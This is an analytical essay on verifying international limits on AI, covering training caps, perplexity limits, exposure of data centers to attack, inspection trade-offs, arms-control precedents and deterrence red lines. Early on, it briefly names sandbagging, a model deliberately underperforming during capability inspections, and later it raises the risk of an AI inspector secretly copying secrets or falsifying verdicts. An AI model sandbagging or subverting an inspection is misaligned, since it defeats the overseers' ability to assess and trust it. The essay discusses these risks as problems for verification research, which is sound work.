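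An error of that size would matter little for a cut from 66 to 20 percent but much more for a training cap. Six percent of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is about 71,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in six weeks.

Someone also has to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact and would rather count too much than too little. They treat work that uses little computing as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's finding that half the methods came from very small experiments. Part of the answer may be that many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so developers still need large experiments to learn which are worth using. If so, a limit on computing would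 slow research considerably without stopping it.

A capability limit avoids the need to classify research but requires reliable tests of the models. Inspectors must test the real model rather than a weaker substitute, without either side stealing the other's secrets. Chip features that let only approved code run could help, although existing chips may not withstand a state's best attackers.

The tests themselves are also inadequate. According to MIRI's March 2026 summary, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list as an open problem sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If a model fails to conduct AI research during an inspection, it may lack the ability, or the inspectors may have given it the wrong tools or instructions.

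### Why a verified cap can still fail

Even if inspectors can verify a training cap perfectly, models could still become much more dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, two years after the states signed the agreement, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at signing.

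To hold capability steady, they would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP over those two years. The lower cap would also make the search for undeclared compute much harder. If inspectors need a year to find a hidden site, the largest one they could safely miss would shrink from about 8,000 H100-equivalents to about 220.

Progress under a cap might be slower than sixfold a year. Developers made those gains while buying far more chips, and Scher cites research showing that several of the most important methods bring different benefits at small and large scales. Developers limited to smaller runs might find fewer such methods.

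Developers can also get more from a finished model by using more computation each time they run it. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or try a problem thousands of times and keep the best attempt. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that this weakens laws based on the scale of a model's training. Caputo also thought that gains from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might be running out. Those gains have since accelerated, but Caputo's point about laws still holds.

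A training cap leaves out much of what the chatbot site could do. In the five weeks the site would need to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, it could instead use an existing trillion-parameter model to write about 50 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to hard problems. None of that counts as training unless the company later trains a model on the results.

More efficient software doesn't weaken an exposure limit in this way, because a data center whose roof couldn't stop a missile remains just as easy to destroy.

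### Limiting what a model has learned

OpenAI's proposal would limit perplexity, a measure of the model itself, so that the limit covers gains from better methods as well as from more chips. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman, in their November 2026 post, called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the technical case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

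To measure perplexity, researchers give a model a text it has never seen and record the probability it assigns to each token before seeing that token. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign. This gives the log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

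OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

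Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. At the recent pace, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what makes the finished model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same score after pretraining,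 but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

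Kaplan also argues that a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods. When the limit rose, they might then advance all at once.

Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would understate its capability. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger agreement, although they prefer other proposals.

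Even honest scores are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total score of 1.4. A model that treats the word as one token scores 1.4 per token, while a model that splits it in two scores 0.7. Measuring the score per character would correct this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

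That would be awkward between rival governments. A developer that obtained the text beforehand could train on it and get a very low score, or avoid similar material and get a high one. Inspectors would have to keep the text secret and run it on the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, a version that companies often don't release. They would also need complete records of what the chips had done, to know that the developer hadn't kept a better model elsewhere in the data center. They would therefore have to solve the main problem of verifying a training cap before they could rely on the test.

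## What inspectors learn and how much trust each check needs

A government might refuse all of these checks even if they worked, because inspectors who can tell what a chip has calculated may also learn how the country's best laboratory trains its models and which of its computers do military work. Defenders of exposure limits can therefore argue that those limits require less trust, since a satellite can photograph a roof without anyone's permission and without revealing any code.

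### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have produced anyway. Such agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is fear of cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states hold back because the same access would show a rival how to defeat them.

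In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The watching state needs a good enough chance of detecting a violation. The watched state needs some assurance that the access won't give the watcher such a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. More access raises both the chance of detection and the danger to the watched state, so an agreement is possible only within a certain range of access.

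> Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating ≤ agreed chance of detection ≤ highest chance the host can safely allow

Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 60 percent chance of detecting it. If the host can safely allow enough access for an 80 percent chance, the two sides can agree on any level of access that gives a chance between 60 and 80 percent. If the host can safely allow only enough for a 40 percent chance, no agreement will work, however much money it would save. When access carries no military danger, there is no upper limit, and the two states in the model can always reach a deal, even if cheating is very tempting.

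Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both concealed the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. Their explanation relies heavily on one cause, but the case shows that a state can refuse inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons.

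### How the two checks compare

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology affect the range of possible agreements. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This determines how much inspectors need to see. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they need to.

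A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so its civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector at one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found the worst arms control record among those that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons and drones. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

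Their forecast is about limits on military uses of AI. A training cap would cover both military and civilian models, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would still have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, so the table below uses "distinguishability" in this broader sense.

| Check | Can inspectors recognize a violation? | What else might they learn? |
|---|---|---|
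| Satellite pictures of a declared site | Usually, for burial and fixed defenses | Little that the rival could not photograph anyway |
| A visit to confirm exposure | Yes, for thick walls and underground halls | The site's layout, its power and cooling connections, and the type of chips |
| National accounts of chips | Only by comparing many records | Suppliers, shortages and the scale of military computing |
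| Workload verification | Only with detailed records | Training methods, customers' data and intelligence work |

An exposure limit that covers dispersal needs every check in the table except workload verification. A training cap needs the chip accounts and workload verification, which are the two most revealing checks. The exposure limit therefore does better on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, though it also needs the chip accounts.

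American officials faced a similar division in 1967 while negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of them argued that a state could often find another's nuclear plants on its own, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." Governments did accept nuclear inspectors. West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use them for industrial espionage, but it also saw that they could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

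Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept nuclear inspectors largely because nuclear plants are isolated. AI data centers are much less isolated, but a state could choose to keep them away from sensitive sites, which Harack and colleagues list among their best practices for verification. For example, a government might do all its frontier training at sites with no military work and open only those to inspectors, but the military sites would then be the obvious place to cheat.

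### Promises that satellites could check

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the model for the MAIM proposal on fortification, shows how negotiators can write commitments that satellites can verify. It allowed each side two defended areas, with up to 100 interceptor launchers in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. It also banned mobile land-based launchers and radars. Verification relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and neither side could use "deliberate concealment measures" to obstruct them.

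The two sides signed the *Interim Agreement* on the same day. It froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and had the same rules on checking and concealment. The negotiators had looked for agreements that each side could check without entering the other's territory, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

Neither ban on concealment required a state to change its existing construction practices. An AI agreement with the same wording would let companies keep roofing their data halls, but would forbid them to build fake cooling towers or disguise a data center as a warehouse.

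These rules were seriously tested in July 1983, when an American satellite detected a ten-story radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). The 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, and this one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Cloud and the long Arctic night had helped hide the construction for several years.

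The two governments then argued about what the radar was for. The Soviet Union said it would track objects in space, which would have exempted it from the rule on early-warning radars. American officials suspected that it would direct a nationwide missile defense. According to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), an internal CIA report concluded in 1986 that the radar was meant to fill a gap in the early-warning system and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. In a memo from the same year, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, a Soviet official wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister did not admit this publicly until 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

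Satellite images had shown where the radar stood, but the dispute over its purpose lasted six years. An exposure limit could avoid some of that trouble by banning structures regardless of their purpose. The case is less encouraging about timing, because a delay of several years in detection is long enough to build most of a data center. A delay that long is less likely now that satellites pass over far more often and some can take images through cloud.

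### Promises that needed visitors

The test-ban talks stalled in 1963 with the Americans asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offering three. The gap had been much wider at first. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the early American demand for 20 inspections a year to a plan to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Americans came down to seven only in February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, which would have narrowed the gap to as few as two inspections a year.

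If one of the 100 tremors had been a secret test and inspectors had chosen at random, they would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 percent chance with seven. With ten secret tests, their chance of finding at least one would have been about 27 percent with three visits and 53 percent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first. But neither government could calculate which of these odds were good enough.

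Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He had some reason to think so. Burr and Montford report that President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outsiders. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

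The previous September, scientists from both countries had suggested using automatic seismic stations, which would be less intrusive because they would record tremors without inspectors present. Kennedy told Khrushchev that two or three stations would be far too few, and his science adviser thought they could not replace visits anyway. Proposals to put monitoring devices in data centers raise the same questions of how many devices are enough and what happens when the readings are unclear.

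The ban on biological weapons is harder still to verify, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the surrounding plant may be full of commercial secrets. The treaty had no standing inspection system as of August 2026, as Daley notes. Politics is part of the reason, since talks on such a system broke down over commercial confidentiality, research on defenses against germ weapons, and export controls. Differences in technology therefore can't account for all of the contrast with missiles.

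### Whether history favors exposure

These cases favor promises about things a rival can see from outside. That helps the case for an exposure limit, but it can also help the case for a cap. Limits on launcher numbers were caps, as were the tonnage limits in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, and neither had inspectors. Britain's navy thought no rival could build a battleship without the world hearing of it.

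The closest AI counterpart would be a limit on the total size of a country's data centers, which analysts could estimate from their cooling equipment. But to guarantee from capacity alone that no training run passed 10^27 FLOP within a year, the agreement would have to limit each country to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 80 megawatts of AI computing. The computing equipment in a single data center, Colossus 2, draws more than fifteen times that. Such a low limit would restrict civilian businesses, a problem that limits on missile launchers did not have because no civilian business depended on missile silos.

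Scholars also disagree about why missile limits became possible. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two sides agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. Limits were difficult then because the Soviet space program used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different.

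Both changes probably helped, but they suggest different approaches for AI. If better sensors made the difference, governments should invest in monitoring equipment. If the technology itself had to change, they should look for ways to make permitted and forbidden work physically different. Chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently would partly do this. Verifying a training cap might then depend largely on counting each type of chip, which would reduce its disadvantage.

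### What a workload check gives away

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a size threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it. To confirm that a run was below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The same information could show how quickly the country can mobilize its computers in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support its military or intelligence agencies. It could also reveal how a leading laboratory organizes its research.

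Even brief reports can reveal a lot if they are regular. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total training computation each week. A sharp rise would show when it began a big run, and a sudden drop might show that the run had failed. A rival could compare the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of chip shipments to work out when the next model would be ready.

AI both eases and worsens this problem. A program good at spotting hidden training in power records will also be good at reconstructing a laboratory's experiments from them. The host also has to consider what future programs might find in records the rival has kept. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of detection for a given amount of access, but also lowers the amount of access the host can safely allow. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room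 for agreement.

These difficulties can make one another worse. A host that fears spying may restrict access, which makes the rival less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement may use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of spying.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" verification is partly a political judgment. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This could work, but how well depended on the geology, on how well the cavity contained the explosion and on whether anyone noticed the digging. Opponents could assume the best case for the cheater on each point. Opponents of a training cap could make the same assumption about distributed training, or about any new method that gets more capability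 from 10^26 FLOP.

An exposure limit involves similar judgments, such as how small a site may escape declaration and how thick a wall counts as hardening. But these questions are easier to settle with evidence that both governments can show to their own skeptics, since a photograph of a bunker is easier for a legislature to understand than an unexplained gap in a log of calculations.

Daley describes a plausible danger, but the history of one treaty suggests that negotiators can escape it. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could visit almost any missile-related site in either country at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors. The two sides later agreed on much narrower access, and in 1987 they signed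 the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials accepted the narrower rules knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

### The exposure check as a list of targets

The strongest objection to the claim that exposure checks require less trust is that they must tell a rival where the data centers are and that nothing protects them. The rival needs this same information to attack. Training checks also expose secrets, but only as a side effect that better methods might prevent.

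States usually guard such information closely. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed extensive monitoring at reactors and enrichment plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman attribute this partly to the danger that inspectors there would collect targeting information for a future war. An inspector who visits a data center to look for reinforced walls will also notice which pipe carries the cooling water and which cables bring in the power.

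Much of this would add little to what great powers already know, since they can find and photograph large sites without help. A state that accepts an exposure limit has also already decided to let its rival keep the means to disable its data centers. A leak to a third party would matter more. Iran and Ukraine have attacked data centers with drones, and a detailed list of weak points would help a weaker attacker more than it would help a government with its own satellites and hypersonic missiles.

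American officials would learn more from a full declaration than Chinese officials would, because public records already reveal much more about American data centers. Coe and Vaynman expect more closed states to find inspections more dangerous for this reason. China might also be reluctant to show how few chips it has. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was for war.

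Under a training cap, a government worries that its rival is lying about its computers. Inspectors can look for evidence of that, since a hidden training run takes weeks and may leave records. An exposure limit also requires a government that has left its data centers open to attack to trust its rival not to destroy them without good reason. Inspectors can't check this, because a decision to attack may leave no evidence until missiles are launched.

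In Coe and Vaynman's model, the central danger of access is that the watching state would do better by exploiting what it learns, which would make the agreement fail. An exposure limit deliberately creates the danger that inspections create by accident. The other side's ability to strike back might still restrain the watching state, but the agreement would then depend on deterrence as well as verification.

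Where satellites can check that AI sites are exposed to attack, verification requires less trust than it does for limits on training and capability, because neither side has to rely on the other's records or instruments. This advantage does not extend to a rule on dispersal.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, finds a similar difference among 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. A public database of news, research papers and shipping information about AI would need no government's consent, and independent researchers could start one soon. Detailed inventories of the hardware at each data center would need a central body with the power to demand them and the ability to keep them confidential. The database could give some help in verifying an exposure limit, but verifying the rule on concentration would require something much closer to the inventories.

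### Inspectors that report only a verdict

Inspectors can sometimes check a promise about a secret without seeing the secret itself. For the 1987 missile treaty, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. This is the best precedent for a check on AI training that reports only whether a state has complied.

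Daley wants any monitoring system to meet a standard called filterability, meaning that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the host check what it collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data center where computers would examine sensitive records without showing them to either government. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a laboratory could use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without disclosing its code or data.

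An AI inspector, which Scher lists as a way to check code, might handle questions too complicated for a sensor or a short proof. After it gave its verdict, the two sides could delete it and everything it had read, whereas a human inspector would remember what was in the building. This may be the most promising way to protect secrets when verifying restrictions on research, where the evidence is scattered through thousands of files.

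Yes-or-no answers can still leak information if the rival chooses the questions. Suppose it may ask whether a model received more than any amount of computation it names. It could start at half of 10^26 FLOP and narrow down the amount by halving the remaining range after each answer.

> Remaining uncertainty after k questions = 10^26 FLOP ÷ 2^k

After ten questions, it would know the amount to within about 10^23 FLOP. The agreement should therefore fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone may ask it. Daley also wants tests of what a rival could learn by combining repeated answers with other information. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley does not think this shows a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

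Someone also has to check that the system itself can be trusted, a problem Harack and colleagues call "Who watches the watchers?" If American engineers built the AI inspector, Chinese officials would worry that it had hidden instructions to copy secrets or report false violations. If both sides built it together, each would still need to examine the finished model, the chips it ran on and the channel that carried its answer. Neither an AI inspector nor a mathematical proof can show by itself that the laboratory has handed over complete records.

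A neutral organization could run the system, but states would then have to trust that organization. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may doubt the organization's impartiality or expect a rival to infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

A government that received only the verdict "violation" would have nothing to show its allies, and the accused state could blame a faulty device. By contrast, when the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the 1972 treaty, it could point to a ten-story radar. To settle a dispute over a verdict, inspectors would need to see the underlying records, which would expose the host's secrets in the cases where it most wanted to protect them. The agreement would have to specify who could see those records and how quickly.

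The two sides could build some confidence by testing the equipment together before they negotiated limits. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too fast for that schedule, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that the two sides could begin separately or through unofficial groups.

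If these methods improve, they will help verify a training cap much more than an exposure limit. A laboratory may eventually be able to prove that it obeyed a cap without revealing how it trained its model, but a state cannot keep a data center open to a rival's attack without revealing where the data center is.

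## Whether exposure restrains a rival whose training cannot be seen

A government may know where a rival's data centers are and that they are undefended, but not when to attack, because the buildings look the same from outside whatever the chips are doing. An attack that comes too early destroys a harmless business and may start a war, and one that comes too late fails because the rival already has the model and has copied it elsewhere.

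Exposure to attack may be easier to verify than a training cap only because it guarantees less. If a government does not know what its rival's chips are doing, the rival's exposure may provide little safety. A government that did know would already have much of the knowledge it needs to verify a cap, so exposure would lose much of its advantage over a cap.

### How a threat depends on information

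A threat gives a state a reason to avoid dangerous work only if that work makes an attack more likely.

> Deterrent effect = (chance of attack if the state runs a dangerous project − chance of attack if it does not) × damage from the attack

Suppose a government can see a rival's AI site but knows nothing about the work inside, and there is a 5 percent chance that the government will bomb the site this year. That chance is the same whatever training the rival runs, so the rival gains no safety by limiting its training.

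Suppose the government's spies raise the alarm about roughly 60 percent of dangerous projects and, by mistake, about 20 percent of harmless ones. If the government attacks after every alarm, running a dangerous project instead of a harmless one raises the owner's risk of attack by about 40 percentage points, so deterrence can work even with quite poor information.

The attacker has a harder problem. Suppose one in ten of 100 sites is dangerous. The spies will raise the alarm about 6 of the 10 dangerous sites and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so three out of four alarms will be false. A government might accept those odds for a hacking operation that delays a rival's training by a week, but probably not for a missile strike on a nuclear power. These figures are invented, but false alarms will be a problem whenever dangerous projects are rare.

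### The missing red line

David Abecassis of MIRI examined this problem in April 2025, using seven conditions for successful deterrence drawn from earlier work on the subject.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
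5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

An exposure limit mainly helps with the fourth condition, because it keeps the sites within reach of attack. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is in the first three conditions.

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react. Using AI systems to write ordinary software is accepted, and a state could switch those systems to AI research so quickly that rivals would have almost no time to notice and respond.

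Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of such research, would mean restricting most frontier development, including much that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow. This is because a developer that only wants a better programming assistant will probably also produce a better AI researcher, and developers cannot predict how good their next model will be.

These difficulties underlie the objection that the strategy is circular, because the threat of sabotage is meant to win inspections but may itself depend on them. Abecassis describes a way out, in which a state threatens other targets, such as harmless AI sites or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail. An exposure limit would not solve the problem either, since it preserves a state's ability to attack but doesn't help it tell when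 to do so.

Abecassis would put the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor far more easily than research. But a state that threatens to attack whenever its rival gathers too many chips is enforcing a limit on compute. His proposal therefore supports the objection that states should agree on limits directly.

### Evidence from chips and buildings

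The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable indicators of a rival's progress. His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on R1 than American developers spent on their leading models, partly because of better algorithms.

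American analysts could also make the opposite mistake. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, they might think it was racing toward superintelligence. Arnold wants governments to also watch new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, along with talent and energy.

Verifying an exposure limit would mostly produce the evidence that Arnold considers insufficient, such as the number of chips and the location of each site. A government would learn little about new algorithms, which developers can test on a few chips and keep secret. Exposure inspections could make leaders overconfident by giving them precise figures for what is easiest to count.

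### The replies from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these criticisms in September 2025. They argue that intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on foreign AI projects, and that most laboratories' security is too weak to stop them. Governments would therefore know something about a rival's training even without inspectors.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to have time to react. They say that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, rather than days or weeks. A long process would make exposure more useful because thousands of AIs doing research need many chips for as long as they work, whereas once a single training run ends, a copy of the model can survive the loss of the data center.

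But a long process helps only if outsiders notice that it has begun. AI systems doing research use chips in much the same way as a chatbot answering customers, so satellites would not reveal a switch from one to the other. Forethought also calculated that, under the deal the AI Futures Project proposes, the process might last only about two weeks by 2033.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia is more cautious because it cannot be sure what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

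In both examples, the threshold is uncertain but the act is easy to see. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and radar can track a jet. When a rival trains a model in secret, the government making the threat may not know that anything has happened, and ambiguity about how it would respond does not make up for that.

Hendrycks and Khoja also treat a rival's refusal of transparency, combined with hardening, as evidence of bad intentions. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a dangerous project. If 90 percent of dangerous states and 60 percent of honest ones would refuse inspectors, a refusal raises the chance only to 14 percent. An honest state might refuse because it fears for its regime's survival, as Iraq did when it obstructed weapons inspectors.

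A refusal would be stronger evidence of dishonesty if the two sides had already agreed what access they owed each other. If only 5 percent of honest states broke such an agreement, the same refusal would raise the chance that the rival was dishonest to 67 percent. Here too, an inspection agreement would provide much of the restraint that MAIM's defenders expect from the threat of attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger argument when they say that poor visibility would cause trouble in any race to superintelligence. Rivals would fear each other's secret progress with or without an exposure limit. But this shows only that MAIM did not create the problem, and an exposure limit still has to help solve it.

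### A visible site with unknown work

Clause A allows a state thirty large sites. Suppose its rival fears that one of them is running a dangerous project but does not know which. To be confident of stopping the project, the rival would have to disable all thirty, including at least 29 harmless ones. Mazarr and his colleagues at the research organization RAND doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hitting thirty sites would be easier, but the attack would still look like the start of a general war.

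Leaders would also have trouble justifying an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and they compare the risks leaders might then accept with those of the Cuban missile crisis. An exposure limit does not provide evidence of such self-improvement.

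Better outside monitoring might at least narrow the search. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether analysts could detect a training run by watching a nearby power grid. If they could, the method would also help verify a cap.

Exposure still has some value when a state does not know what work its rival is doing, because it might find out later. A defector might reveal in March that a particular site had begun a dangerous project in January. If the site is in open country, the state can still attack it, whereas a warning about a well-protected bunker may come too late to be useful. The value of exposure is therefore limited by the chance that a warning arrives in time.

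The agreement would also create one clear red line, against burying a declared data center. If a state began to bury one, satellites could probably see it, and both governments would know it was a violation. This red line meets the second and third conditions for deterrence but not the first, because a state can train a dangerous model without burying a data center.

### A visible site with partial intelligence

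Governments are more likely to have some information than none. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president. The participants learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

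Even with the reports, participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the 12-month goal were realistic and how much time they had to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action. The exercise suggests that leaders can have good intelligence about a rival's plans and still disagree about whether those plans are dangerous.

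Partial intelligence is most useful when a government has a range of responses, such as MAIM's escalation ladder. A rough warning might justify more spying or a demand for an explanation, and a stronger one might justify covert sabotage. The government would want far better evidence before launching missiles. Even if three out of four alarms are false, it can check them all with milder steps before doing anything irreversible.

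The argument that an exposure limit requires less knowledge than a cap is strongest when a rival's training cannot be seen. If a spy reported that a laboratory had moved most of its chips to automated AI research, that could be enough for a government to start sabotage, even if the spy did not know how much computation any model had received. To prove a breach of a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the government would have to show that a model had received, say, 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 0.9 × 10^26. It might also have to show the evidence to allies, which could expose the spy.

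But a rough warning is also useful under a cap. The agreement could let either side demand an inspection when it had reason for suspicion, and leave the proof to the inspectors. A warning strong enough to justify sabotage should also justify an inspection. Unlike a cap, exposure lets the government act without waiting for proof, but this means it will sometimes sabotage a project that broke no rule.

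States may also lose their intelligence on rivals' training. Arnold thinks that leading Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, and that either side might spread false information to make its progress look slower. A state could also improve its computer security without violating any exposure limit that inspectors could verify, and its rival would then be unable to observe the work or covertly sabotage it. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

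### Slow progress with no clear line

Suppose AI systems do 40 percent of the research at a laboratory in January, and their share grows by two percentage points a month. They will be doing 90 percent of it in just over two years, but no month will look much different from the one before. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", because a state can approach a dangerous ability in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages are arguably already visible in how much AI developers rely on AI programming tools.

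A more exact red line might not help. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger itself. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and the researchers interviewed disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to govern automated research.

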